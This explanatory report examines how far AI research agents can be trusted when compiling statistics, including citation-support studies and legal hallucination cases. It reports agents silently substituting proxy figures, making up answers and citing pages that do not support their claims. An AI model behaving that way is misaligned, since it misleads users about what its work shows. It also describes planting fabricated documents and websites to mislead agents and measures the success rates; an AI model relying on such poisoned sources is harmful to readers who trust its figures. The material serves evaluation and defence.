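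Nineteen systems replied that the paper had no such result. Perplexity's standard model gave the range for three learners without saying that it had changed the question. Google's AI search also gave the figures for three learners, but added a correction further down. Gemini Fast gave a number before noting that the library didn't exist. The other three each made up an answer. One of them reported a bias of 0.019, while the actual range for three learners was about −0.003 to −0.002.

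So only one of the 25 systems clearly made an undisclosed substitution, and it did so on one question. The instructor warns that answers vary between runs, so this result doesn't reliably show how often that system makes such substitutions. The number of refusals was high, probably because the task was easier than DeepHalluBench, where most of the commercial agents usually answered questions that had no answer. Here the systems already had the right paper and only had to notice that a setting was missing.

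Bentham and Srikumar (2026), in *InfiniteScienceGym*, tested more questions of this kind on simulated research data, including some that the data couldn't answer. An unanswerable question might ask for the median of a variable that wasn't numerical, or set conditions that no row met. The best models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, recognised 80–83% of the unanswerable questions. The researchers don't report how many of the wrong answers used a substitute measure. All the models also had trouble selecting the right files and rows, so even a correct calculation could answer a different question from the one the user asked.

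An agent is especially likely to use a substitute when it is easier to see than the real figure. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, the search results showed each product's base price, but the price of the version the user needed appeared only on the product's own page. GPT-5.6 Terra, set to reason only briefly, bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, always the one with the misleading base price. An agent compiling court fines could similarly take the amount in the headline, which a lawyer's opponent requested, instead of the amount the judge ordered.

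Models also differ in whether they disclose a change. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) observed 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip. In tasks where the user's requirements conflicted, most GPT and Claude models explained the conflict and offered an alternative. Qwen's and especially Google's models more often broke or changed a requirement without making that clear. These differences on everyday tasks may not carry over to statistics.

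### Signs that a reader can see

Some warning signs are visible in the finished answer.

| Sign | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| A total with no statement of how many candidates the agent examined | Silent sampling |
| A total that equals a common tool limit, such as 10, 100 or 200 | A cut-off list |
| Words such as "evaluated", "cross-checked" or "enumerated" instead of "read" | The agent counted or searched documents without reading them |
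| Records bunched in one court, a few months or the first letters of the alphabet | The agent stopped partway through |
| A source that uses a different word from the table, such as "traffic" instead of "adoption" | Proxy substitution |
| A source that covers a different year, country or unit | Proxy substitution |
| A number followed by a remark that the exact figure was unavailable | A figure for a similar case |

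Each sign can have an innocent explanation. There might be exactly 100 decisions, or one court might have issued most of them. The list is based on the cases above and on how search tools work, and nobody has measured what share of errors it would catch.

An answer without any of these signs can still be wrong. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) argues that a reviewer who sees only the finished work may miss an undisclosed change in procedure, and that people easily assume a file supports a claim just because the file exists. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), experts marked the failures in 50 research runs. A language model that saw only the transcript found 64% of them, while an agent that could also open the code, logs and data found 81%. The later section on auditing a dataset explains how to use such records.

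### When a sample or a proxy is legitimate

Statisticians use samples and proxies all the time. What makes an agent's use of them misleading is that it doesn't disclose them.

Suppose an agent has a list of 500 decisions and time to read 100. It could draw 100 at random and report, "Mean fine $4,200, from a random sample of 100 of the 500 decisions listed; 95% interval about $3,400 to $5,000." A reader can use that figure and knows how far to trust it. The agent could also report, "Mean fine $5,000 in the 60 decisions that appeared first in the search results." That is honest too, and it lets the reader see the bias, but disclosing the bias doesn't remove it. Because the 60 aren't a random sample, the figure describes only those decisions.

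When an agent uses a proxy, it should state what the source measures, why it didn't use the target quantity, and any evidence of how closely the two agree. "iOS accounts for 69% of web traffic from smartphones in Japan" would have been legitimate in OpenAI's table if the number had been right. A reader who wanted the number of phones would then have known to look elsewhere.

*proxymate* (2026), which describes a software package for checking proxies, notes that companies often use an easily available measure when the real outcome is hard to observe. It recommends checking a proxy against cases where the true value is available. Those cases also have to represent the whole population, because a proxy can look accurate on an unrepresentative sample and still give a biased total. For example, an agent might take fines from news stories instead of court orders, and check 20 famous cases where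 both are available. Even if the amounts matched in all 20, news stories might still misreport the fines in obscure cases or leave them out.

The disclosure should be in the same sentence or table cell as the number. Google's AI search corrected itself in the test with the missing library, but someone who copied the first line of its answer into a spreadsheet would have recorded the result for three learners as the result for two.

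## Whether the cited sources support the figures

Any reader of a research agent's report can open its citations, but few see its trace. Researchers who have checked thousands of citations find that most links work and lead to a page on the right topic, but that the page often doesn't support the sentence citing it. They disagree about how often this happens, partly because they count different things. A figure can also be false even when the cited page supports it, because some of the web pages that AI tools read contain invented statistics.

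### Working links and unsupported claims

*Cited but Not Verified*, a May 2026 study by researchers at the consultancy PwC, tested the citations in reports written by 14 models. Each model ran in an agent with web search and wrote reports on questions from two public test sets, BrowseComp and DeepResearch Bench. DeepResearch Bench has 100 research tasks and is unrelated to Bosse and colleagues' Deep Research Bench.

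A program split the reports into sentences, paired each sentence with its citation, and tested whether the link worked. An AI judge read the first 5,000 characters of the page, about 800 words, and decided whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence. The judge then compared the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. It accepted claims that the page supported or was consistent with, and rejected claims that the page contradicted or didn't mention, as well as any it was unsure about.

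| Model | Link works | Page relevant | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The 11 leading models scored between 39% and 77% on support. Three open models scored between 24% and 51%, but produced a cited report for only 17–40% of the questions.

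The judge rejected more than half of GPT-5.4's claims, even though someone who clicked on its links and glanced at the pages would have found almost nothing wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than the older Opus 4.5.

The scores probably come from fewer than the study's 130 questions. The share of questions for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, and some of these shares, such as 83.3%, aren't possible with 130 questions. Each model may have answered only 30.

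### How the scoring can overstate failure

The PwC researchers reviewed 50–100 of the judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it, but they don't report how often they agreed with it. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time, for supported and unsupported claims alike. If 80% of a model's claims are supported, the judge accepts 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of them. If only 30% are supported, it accepts 34%. Errors like these lower the scores of good models and raise those of bad ones, whereas a judge that rejects every doubtful claim lowers every model's score.

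The judge may also have seen only part of a page. The study mentions the 5,000-character limit only for the relevance check and doesn't specify how much text the judge read for the support check. If the same limit applied, the judge would have rejected a correct figure for a fine that appeared only at the end of a long ruling.

The program's rule for pairing sentences with citations probably matters more. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program assigns it to every uncited sentence in the passage. Suppose an agent writes, "Courts issued 500 such decisions in 2025. The average fine was $4,160. In one case, the court ordered a lawyer to pay $5,000," and then links to the ruling in that case. The program tests all three sentences against the ruling, and the first two fail.

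The rule reflects how people write, since they often put one citation at the end of a paragraph. A reader can't tell which sentences the citation supports either, so the citation in this example is bad even if all three sentences are true. But the score treats an unclear citation the same as a false figure, which is a much worse fault. The program also checks each source separately, so a claim that needs two sources together can fail against both.

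Compiled statistics are the most likely to fail this kind of check, because a strict judge would reject an average the agent calculated itself, even when every row and the arithmetic are correct.

Other features of the method hide failures. The judge accepts claims that are merely consistent with the page, and sentences that no citation covers aren't scored. The true support rate could therefore be above or below the published one. The ranking could also partly reflect citation style, because the pairing rule lowers a model's score less if it puts a link after every sentence.

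### More searching, less support

The PwC researchers also tested two models with limits ranging from 2 to 150 tool calls (single actions such as searches). The share of supported claims fell as the limit rose, but at least 92% of the links worked and led to relevant pages at every limit.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
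| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The study gives the average fall as about 42%, but this is in percentage points: 62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The figures for two calls are the least certain. The study doesn't give the number of citations behind them, and 78.6% and 80.0% could be as few as 11 out of 14 and 4 out of 5. If Claude's 80.0% came from only five citations, its 95% interval would run from 38% to 96%, which includes Claude's score at 150 calls. However, Claude's scores fall almost steadily as the number of calls rises, so chance alone is a less likely explanation. GPT-5.4's fall from 46% at 10 calls to 17% at 150 is harder to dismiss as chance, but only nine points of it came between 10 and 100 calls, and the rest came between 100 and 150.

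*Cited but Not Verified* attributes the decline to information overload, meaning that a model with more pages in its input more easily mixes up which fact came from which page. The pairing rule could also produce a decline. If more searching leads to longer paragraphs, more uncited sentences come before each link and more of them fail. The study doesn't report how many sentences each citation covered, so we can't separate the two explanations. It also doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% in the main test, which is higher than its score at any limit of 10 or more calls.

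These results may be compatible with OpenRouter's WideSearch runs, where more searching raised the share of correct cells, because WideSearch doesn't score citations. An agent that searches more may find more correct values but also cite the wrong page for more of them, which would make the table more accurate but harder to check.

### Comparing every claim with every source

When a cited page doesn't support a claim, another source in the same report might. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, therefore compared every claim with every source that the answer listed. They record the results in two grids of ones and zeros, with a row for each claim and a column for each source. Grid *C* marks which sources the answer cites for each claim, and grid *F* marks which sources support it. Here is an invented example with both grids combined:

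| Claim | Court ruling | News story | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine was $5,000 | Supports, not cited | Cited, supports | Supports, not cited |
| The ruling dates from 22 June 2023 | Cited, supports | – | Supports, not cited |
| The average fine in 2025 was $4,160 | – | Cited, doesn't support | – |

Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the claim, and citation thoroughness is the share of supporting sources that the answer cites:

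accuracy = Σ(*C* × *F*) / Σ*C* = 2/3

thoroughness = Σ(*C* × *F*) / Σ*F* = 2/5

One claim in three is unsupported because no listed source gives the average. DeepTRACE has five other measures: the share of claims relevant to the question, the share of listed sources that the answer cites, the share of listed sources needed to support the answer's claims, whether answers to debate questions are one-sided, and whether those answers are overconfident.

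The team put 303 questions to nine AI search tools and research agents in August 2025. These are the results for five research agents:

| Research agent | Citations whose source supports the claim | Relevant claims that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| You.com | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 97.5% |
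| Gemini | 50.3% | 53.6% |

The second column is hard to reconcile with the first. Perplexity's answers had about six citations each, so if 58% were accurate, sources supported up to three or four claims per answer. But the answers had about seven relevant claims each, so if sources supported 2.5% of those, they supported well under one relevant claim per answer on average. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to claims that the judge considered irrelevant to the question.

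GPT-5's scores for relevance, source necessity and thoroughness are all exactly 87.5%, and its share of unsupported claims is the remaining 12.5%, which would be an odd coincidence. Gemini's accuracy is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text. The citation accuracy figures look more plausible than the shares of unsupported claims, but they also call for some caution.

The AI judge also didn't always agree with human annotators. In 100 comparisons, their judgments had a correlation of 0.62, which would mean 81% agreement if each accepted half of the claims. The team also left out about 15% of the pages because the extraction tool couldn't read them.

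### Dead and invented links

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch checked whether the cited pages exist, which is simpler than checking whether they support the figures. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, they requested each link and, if it failed, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine. They classed a failed link as dead if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't.

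For Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, 18.5% of links failed and 13.3% were apparently invented. For OpenAI's agent, the figures were 10.1% and 3.5%. Eight ordinary chat models with web search invented 3.0–8.8% of their links.

The study concludes that research agents invent a larger share of their links than chat models do, 10.7% against 4.8%. But the difference comes from one product, Gemini, which supplied 73% of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than six of the eight chat models.

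Rao and colleagues describe their rates as conservative lower bounds, but the rates could also be too high. They acknowledge in a footnote that a real page counts as invented if the archive never saved it. A small court's website is more likely to have such pages than a national newspaper's.

A short program called urlhealth helps models correct bad links by classifying each link as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. Three models could run it on their own citations and replace any that failed. On 435 questions, the share of failed links in the final answers dropped from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

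The results also depend on the model. The much smaller GPT-5 nano ran the program but kept proposing links that the program had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links still failed. For the three larger models, the status of 10–20% of links remained unknown, often because a site blocked automated visitors or required payment. When the researchers opened 600 of these links in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

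Urlhealth takes few resources to run and is worth using, but it tests only whether a page exists. A model could replace an invented link with a link to a live page that doesn't contain the figure, and the new link would pass. The researchers didn't test whether the new links supported the claims.

### Why the rates differ

The studies report very different failure rates because they examine different units and apply different standards. The table adds the rates from DeepHalluBench, the test by Zhan and colleagues that also used everything the agent had retrieved.

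| Study | Unit | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Link | The page is gone and the archive has no copy | 3.5% and 13.3% (two agents) |
| Zhan and colleagues | Claim | No page that the agent retrieved supports it | 10–15% (five commercial agents) |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Citation | The cited source doesn't support the claim | 21–50% (five agents) |
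| *Cited but Not Verified* | Sentence with its citation | The judge isn't satisfied that the page supports it | 23–61% (11 leading models) |

Citation failure rates generally rise as the test gets stricter. Invented links are serious but fairly rare. Agents much more commonly cite a real page that doesn't support the claim, and often they had read another page that does. Zhan and colleagues counted this last group separately, which keeps their failure rate lower.

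The studies' questions also differ. More than half of DeepTRACE's were debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. Judging whether a source supports an argument is harder than checking whether it contains a number. *Cited but Not Verified* and the link study both used questions from DeepResearch Bench, but the leading models' links in *Cited but Not Verified* worked 94–100% of the time, compared with only 82% and 90% for the two research agents in the link study. Rao and colleagues used older reports that others had collected, so some of the cited pages had had time to disappear.

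None of these studies reports its main results separately for numbers, so they don't show how often a figure in a table appears on the page cited for it. A fine should be easier to verify than an argument, because the amount is either in the ruling or not. But a grader checking the citation could miss a wrong number if the page supports the rest of the sentence.

### A website of invented statistics

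All the support checks above treat the cited page as correct. In March 2026, Metehan Yesilyurt, a researcher at Peec AI, tested what happens when the page is wrong. *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (Yesilyurt, 2026) describes combining 300 topics, mostly in digital marketing, with 200 countries and having a small OpenAI model write a page for each combination. Each page had five statistics, which the model made up as projections for 2026. It wrote all the pages in under half an hour.

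Later accounts put the total at about 50,000 pages. Yesilyurt (2026) writes in *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* that every figure was deliberately false. Nobody checked the figures, so a few may be roughly right by chance.

OpenAI's crawler, which collects pages in bulk, made more than 29,000 requests in the first 12 hours. These requests don't show that ChatGPT used the pages. Seven months later, Yesilyurt reported that ChatGPT had opened the pages about 72,000 times in 30 days to answer users' questions. More than 330 other websites, including Shopify, DHL and Bluehost, linked to the pages. An investment research note from Qatar's largest financial group, an academic article and an Indian business publication had used the figures.

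ChatGPT can open a page without repeating its figures. Visiting programs can also give a false name, so Search Engine Journal recommends checking their IP addresses against the lists that AI companies publish. Yesilyurt built such a check for the site's own traffic counter in March, but the 72,000 figure comes from the hosting company Cloudflare, according to KIberblick's *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (2026). The link counts also don't show how people found the site. Some may have used Google, although the site had become nearly invisible there after two updates to the search engine.

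Yesilyurt also has a commercial interest in the result. Peec AI serves companies that want to appear in AI answers, and KIberblick points out that the company's article on the experiment ends with tips for getting statistics pages cited. Outsiders can't verify the traffic figures, and Yesilyurt doesn't name the article or the financial group.

The design also made the site harder for an AI system to recognise as fake. A notice on the home page explained the experiment, but Yesilyurt encoded it so that people saw it in their browsers and crawlers didn't.

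Yesilyurt's site had a page for each of 200 countries on each topic, and for compiled statistics this structure is the most worrying part. A real statistical agency rarely has data for every country, so a table of real data usually has gaps. An agent that used the site for a country comparison could fill every cell with made-up numbers from the site, each with a working link to a page that contains exactly that number.

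Planted information doesn't always get into answers. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that researchers posted about invented topics on websites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited one made-up concept within a week, but the other topics mostly didn't appear.

### One misleading document

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents accept a false source when one is available. (A different team created the counting test AGGBench.) For each of the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, a language model invented a false conclusion with specific numbers and wrote documents supporting it. One document described a made-up chemistry software feature that supposedly improved accuracy by at least 17.3%, and cited a made-up survey in which 92% of 327 research groups had adopted it.

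The team confirmed by hand that all 100 conclusions were false. It then added the documents to the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models, without publishing anything on the web. A report counted as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it just mentioned or refuted it. In 300 reports that people also graded, the AI judge's verdicts matched theirs 99.7% of the time.

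No report reached the false conclusion without planted documents, but 54.7% did with one. More documents made little difference, and the rate peaked at 61.0% with three. Documents that looked like academic papers misled the agents most often (61.0%) and social media posts least often (37.5%).

Timing had a larger effect. In this experiment, the agents could meet up to three documents.

| When the documents appeared | Reports with the false conclusion |
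|---|---|
| In the first search results | 40.5% |
| In later searches | 44.2% |
| At the end of the last search results before writing | 85.5% |

An agent that reads a false document early can still find later pages that contradict it or push it out of the notes. This can't happen after the last search, so an agent compiling court fines might be especially vulnerable when it runs a final search to fill the last few gaps.

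The 54.7% is not the chance that an ordinary report is wrong. For each agent, Zhu and colleagues split the rate into two parts:

share of reports misled = share that retrieved a false document × share of those that adopted its conclusion

WebThinker running on Qwen3.5, for example, retrieved a planted document in 98.0% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 51.0% of those, or 50.0% of all tasks. The agents nearly always found the planted documents because the researchers had written them to match the question. On the open web, agents would probably retrieve false documents much less often. If 1% of the rows in a 400-row table led the agent to a false page and it believed half of those pages, about two rows would be wrong. Many more could be wrong if a single bad source covered a whole column, as Yesilyurt's site could.

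The team also tested Google's commercial agent, Gemini Deep Research, which adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. But the user supplied these documents as files, which an agent has some reason to trust.

The models could recognise the documents as false when asked directly whether they were true. Before the experiment, five models with web search checked each document, and the team kept only those that all five classed as misleading. Three of these models later ran the agents, but the agents often didn't check the documents.

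Safeguards only partly protected the research agent DeerFlow from planted documents. Without them, DeerFlow was misled in 60–76% of reports. Instructing it to rely on primary or independent sources lowered this to 37–57%, and having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim lowered it to 20–58%. With both safeguards, the range was 15–62%, depending on the model. The second agent searched the same collection, so it could find the planted documents again and accept them as confirmation.

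### What a support check can establish

A passed support check establishes that the cited page contains the claim. Whether the page is right is a separate question. A failed check doesn't make the claim false either, because the agent may have taken a correct figure from another page. Here is how the two citation checks handle the faults in a table of court fines:

| Fault | Existence check | Support check |
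|---|---|---|
| Invented ruling with an invented link | Fails | Has no page to examine |
| Real ruling, wrong fine | Passes | Fails |
| Right fine, link to the wrong ruling | Passes | Fails, although the fine is right |
| False fine copied from an unreliable website | Passes | Passes |
| Amount that a lawyer requested, listed as the fine | Passes | Passes if the checker looks only for the number |
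| Missing decision | Has no link to test | Has no claim to test |
| Average calculated incorrectly from correct rows | Passes for each row | Passes for each row |

A support check is therefore most useful on single rows, where one page should contain one value.

To catch a false page, the checker has to find out where its figure came from. KIberblick recommends asking who collected a number, when and by what method. For a court fine, that means reading the judge's order rather than a news story. Yesilyurt's pages would fail this test because nobody had collected any data for them.

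Asking for a second source wouldn't help if two of the 330 sites that linked to Yesilyurt's pages had copied the same number.

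## Invented citations in court filings and consultancy reports

Courts have more experience with invented citations than almost anyone else. Lawyers have a reason to look up the judgments the other side cites, and if one doesn't exist, the judge may write a public decision about it. These decisions often record who added the citation, who should have checked it and who found the error. Consulting firms have also published invented sources, but their reports had no opposing side to check them, and outsiders found the errors after publication.

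### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the database of AI hallucination cases in April 2025. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

Charlotin lists a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds, or implies, that someone relied on hallucinated material. The court doesn't have to establish that AI was used. Most entries concern lawyers or people representing themselves, but the list also includes a German court expert who lost the entire fee and a Colombian judge whose order contained two false quotations.

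Each entry classifies the faults, and the categories correspond fairly well to the two citation checks.

| Category | Example in the database | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | Four nonexistent cases in *Grimmer v. Citibank* (Minnesota) | Existence check |
| False quotes | An invented quotation from case law in *LaRoche v. Sterett* (Vermont) | Support check |
| Misrepresented | Three wrongly described judgments in *Matter of Matos* (New York) | Support check |
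| Outdated advice | A repealed law in *Lewis v. Eagle County* (Colorado) | Neither |

A repealed law passes both checks because the text exists and contains what the lawyer claims. A statistic that an agency has since revised also passes. To catch either, the checker needs a record of later changes.

The database listed 129 decisions in mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 712 at the end of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it listed 2,334.

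That total includes only filings where somebody noticed the false citation, the court wrote about it and Charlotin found the decision, so it doesn't measure how many false filings there were. Growth in the total could come from more false citations, closer checking by opponents or better searching by Charlotin. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered, but nobody knows how many false citations went unnoticed.

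The same problem affects the apparent decline in 2026, which Charlotin attributes mostly to better AI models. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Subtracting these from the database's total leaves 944 decisions from before 2026, but the database had only 712 at the end of December 2025. Charlotin must have added about 230 older decisions since then, increasing the pre-2026 count by about a third. Similar late additions for 2026 could shrink or erase the 19% drop between the first and third quarters.

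### Three lists of the same decisions

Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of American law, put a notice on decisions that discuss unverifiable citations. In June 2026, UNC Law Library compared the number of decisions that had these notices to the number of American cases in Charlotin's database.

| List | Federal | State and territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
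| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The lists differ much more for state courts than for federal ones. Westlaw has 10% fewer federal decisions than Charlotin's database but 55% fewer state decisions. A research agent that used Westlaw would report that 81% of the decisions came from federal courts, while one that used Charlotin's database would report 68%. Differing definitions may explain some of the gap, and Charlotin's longer list may also be incomplete. The comparison doesn't include the number of decisions that appear on more than one list, which would help estimate how many all three miss.

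An agent could also go wrong by treating the average of the database's monetary penalties column as the average fine, because the column includes awards of legal fees as well as fines. In *Lewis v. Eagle County*, for instance, the $28,000 consists of a $3,000 fine and $25,000 in costs. Another entry gives a costs order as one dollar, which looks like a placeholder. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 587 American entries involving lawyers in October. Only 158 had an amount above one dollar. The median of those amounts was $3,000 and the maximum was $110,204.38.

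Langham (2026) counted monetary sanctions in 97 of the 524 American cases from 2025 (19%), but in 58 of the 668 from 2026 up to late July (9%). Judges may have become more lenient, but the 2026 share could also rise, because many entries are orders for a lawyer to explain, and a fine can follow months later.

Deciding which cases belong is hard even with the ruling at hand. One Kansas entry in Charlotin's database notes that the court didn't determine whether the brief contained hallucinations, but Charlotin's own checking program found at least two. The database's general rule would exclude this case, though Charlotin allows for judgment calls. In December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief whose author denied using generative AI to write that section. The court didn't determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports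 that another tracker still listed the case among 48 documented AI incidents. The tracker's entry accurately described the lawyer's denial, so checking the summary against the ruling would not have revealed that the case was wrongly counted.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

The problem became famous through a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. One of the passenger's lawyers asked ChatGPT for precedents, a colleague signed the brief, and neither looked up the cases. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find several of them and told the court. When the judge ordered copies, the passenger's lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had written.

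In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel imposed the $5,000 penalty mentioned earlier. He also ordered the lawyers to notify their client and the real judges whom ChatGPT had named as authors of the invented opinions. The penalty was partly for what the lawyers did after the error came to light. According to Vaquill, the court found that they had acted in bad faith, based on "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements.

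Castel attached one of the fake cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to the ruling as an example. UNC Law Library recounts that Westlaw and Lexis then loaded its full text, with links to other fake cases. Both companies removed the text within days. Until then, someone who searched either database for *Varghese* could have found it and concluded it was real. The lasting damage seems small, since by June 2026 only one other court had cited the case, to describe the danger of fake cases.

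### *Ayinde v. Haringey*

In the High Court case *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a man sued the council for failing to give him temporary housing. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still in training, cited five cases that don't exist. The law centre that hired her did not routinely check barristers' citations.

One of the five, *El Gendi v. Camden*, had the reference [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin), which belongs to a real dispute over a charity's business rates. A program that tested only whether the reference existed would have accepted it, so a checker has to compare the case name and subject as well.

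The council's solicitor found the errors and wrote to the law centre on 4 February 2025. The centre repeatedly asked Forey for copies of the cases, but it received none and didn't look for them elsewhere. In March it sent a reply that Forey had drafted, which dismissed the errors as "cosmetic". The council applied for its costs, and in April a judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each and referred the matter to their regulators.

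In June, two senior judges decided that Forey's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but chose not to start them. They wrote that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. They also expect the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to make sure these checks happen.

Nobody established where the five cases came from. Forey denied using AI tools for legal research, but later suggested that AI summaries in ordinary web searches might have played a part. The judges thought Forey had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and denied it. Anyone counting citations invented by AI must therefore decide whether to include one of the best-known English examples.

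The judges also considered an £89.4 million claim against Qatar National Bank. The New Law Journal reports that the solicitor relied on the client's research, which included 18 fake cases. According to Stephenson Harwood's *Law and error*, the client had used public AI tools, and the court referred the solicitor to the regulator.

### *Johnson v. Dunn*

The most detailed account of failed checking is *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. It concerns two motions that Butler Snow, a large law firm with a written AI policy, filed for a former head of Alabama's prisons.

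Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added them to two motions without looking them up. William Cranford, who signed and filed the motions, checked the additions only for grammar and typing errors. William Lunsford, who led the practice group and whose name was on both motions, skimmed one and didn't review the other. Cranford and Lunsford assumed that whoever added a citation had checked it.

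The opposing lawyers, who represented a prisoner, found five false citations and reported them on 15 May 2025, eight days after Butler Snow filed the first motion. The court searched for each case itself, found none that matched, and demanded an explanation the next day.

Butler Snow then reviewed 40 sets of court records to find out whether there were more invented citations, and paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to review them independently. Twenty-eight lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. They found no more invented cases and no real case that was irrelevant to the point it was cited for.

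Four of the five false citations were in a single paragraph of the first motion, so checking any one of those four would have revealed the problem. If the five had been among 2,400 citations and an auditor had checked 100 at random, the chance of missing all five would have been about 81%. An auditor who knows that one person or one search supplied a group of rows should therefore check some rows from every group.

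Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities. She also required them to give her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. She didn't impose a fine, writing that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". An average of fines would therefore leave out one of the sternest responses to invented citations.

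Butler Snow argued that real cases supported the same legal points. Manasco called that "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to reduce the penalty because of it. Forey had made a similar argument, which also failed. The courts' position makes sense for statistics too, since a reader has no reason to rely on a total that is right only because its errors cancel.

### Appeals courts and subtler errors in 2026

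Several American appeals courts issued sanctions in 2026, and Vaquill summarises two of the rulings. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and cited Charlotin's database. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It also imposed a certification requirement on their firm for two years. The lawyers had filed a motion to correct their errors without admitting that they had used AI. Both courts wrote that more openness might have led to lighter penalties.

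*Lnu* also illustrates the problem of duplicates. Charlotin's database lists an order of 4 November 2025 in *Lnu v. Bondi* that demanded an explanation for two invented cases and two false quotations. The order probably comes from an earlier stage of the same lawsuit, because cases naming the attorney general are renamed when a new one takes office. But "Lnu" stands for "last name unknown" and appears in many immigration cases, so an agent would have to compare docket numbers to be sure.

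*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case from November 2026 in which a lawyer's brief cited only real cases but attributed invented quotations to them. After learning that the quotations didn't exist, the lawyer removed the quotation marks and left the inaccurate descriptions in place. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm.

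Every case cited in that brief exists, so checking only for existence would have found no problem. Searching only for false quotations would have missed what was still wrong with the correction, so a checker who reports an error needs to reread the source after the author fixes it. Authors sometimes introduce new errors as well. In a New York foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the opposing lawyer found six fake cases in the opening brief, and the defendant's later filings brought the total to 23 fake citations. Charlotin's database includes a plaintiff whose "Case Law Verification Index" contained further hallucinations.

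### Research tools sold to lawyers

Products made for legal research can also give lawyers false citations. In a Stanford-led study in 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues tested tools that retrieve legal documents before answering, much as a research agent does. The hallucination rates in their 2025 article were 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or if its source didn't support it, so these rates cover much more than invented cases.

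Those rates no longer describe current products, but the problem persists. In *United States v. Farris*, a Sixth Circuit ruling of April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* quotes the court's view that the duty to verify applies "no matter the tools attorneys use". Charlotin's database names a tool in 117 American entries involving lawyers, and Vaquill found that about 30 to 40 of these name a product sold to lawyers. This count doesn't show whether such products are safer or riskier than ChatGPT, since nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with each.

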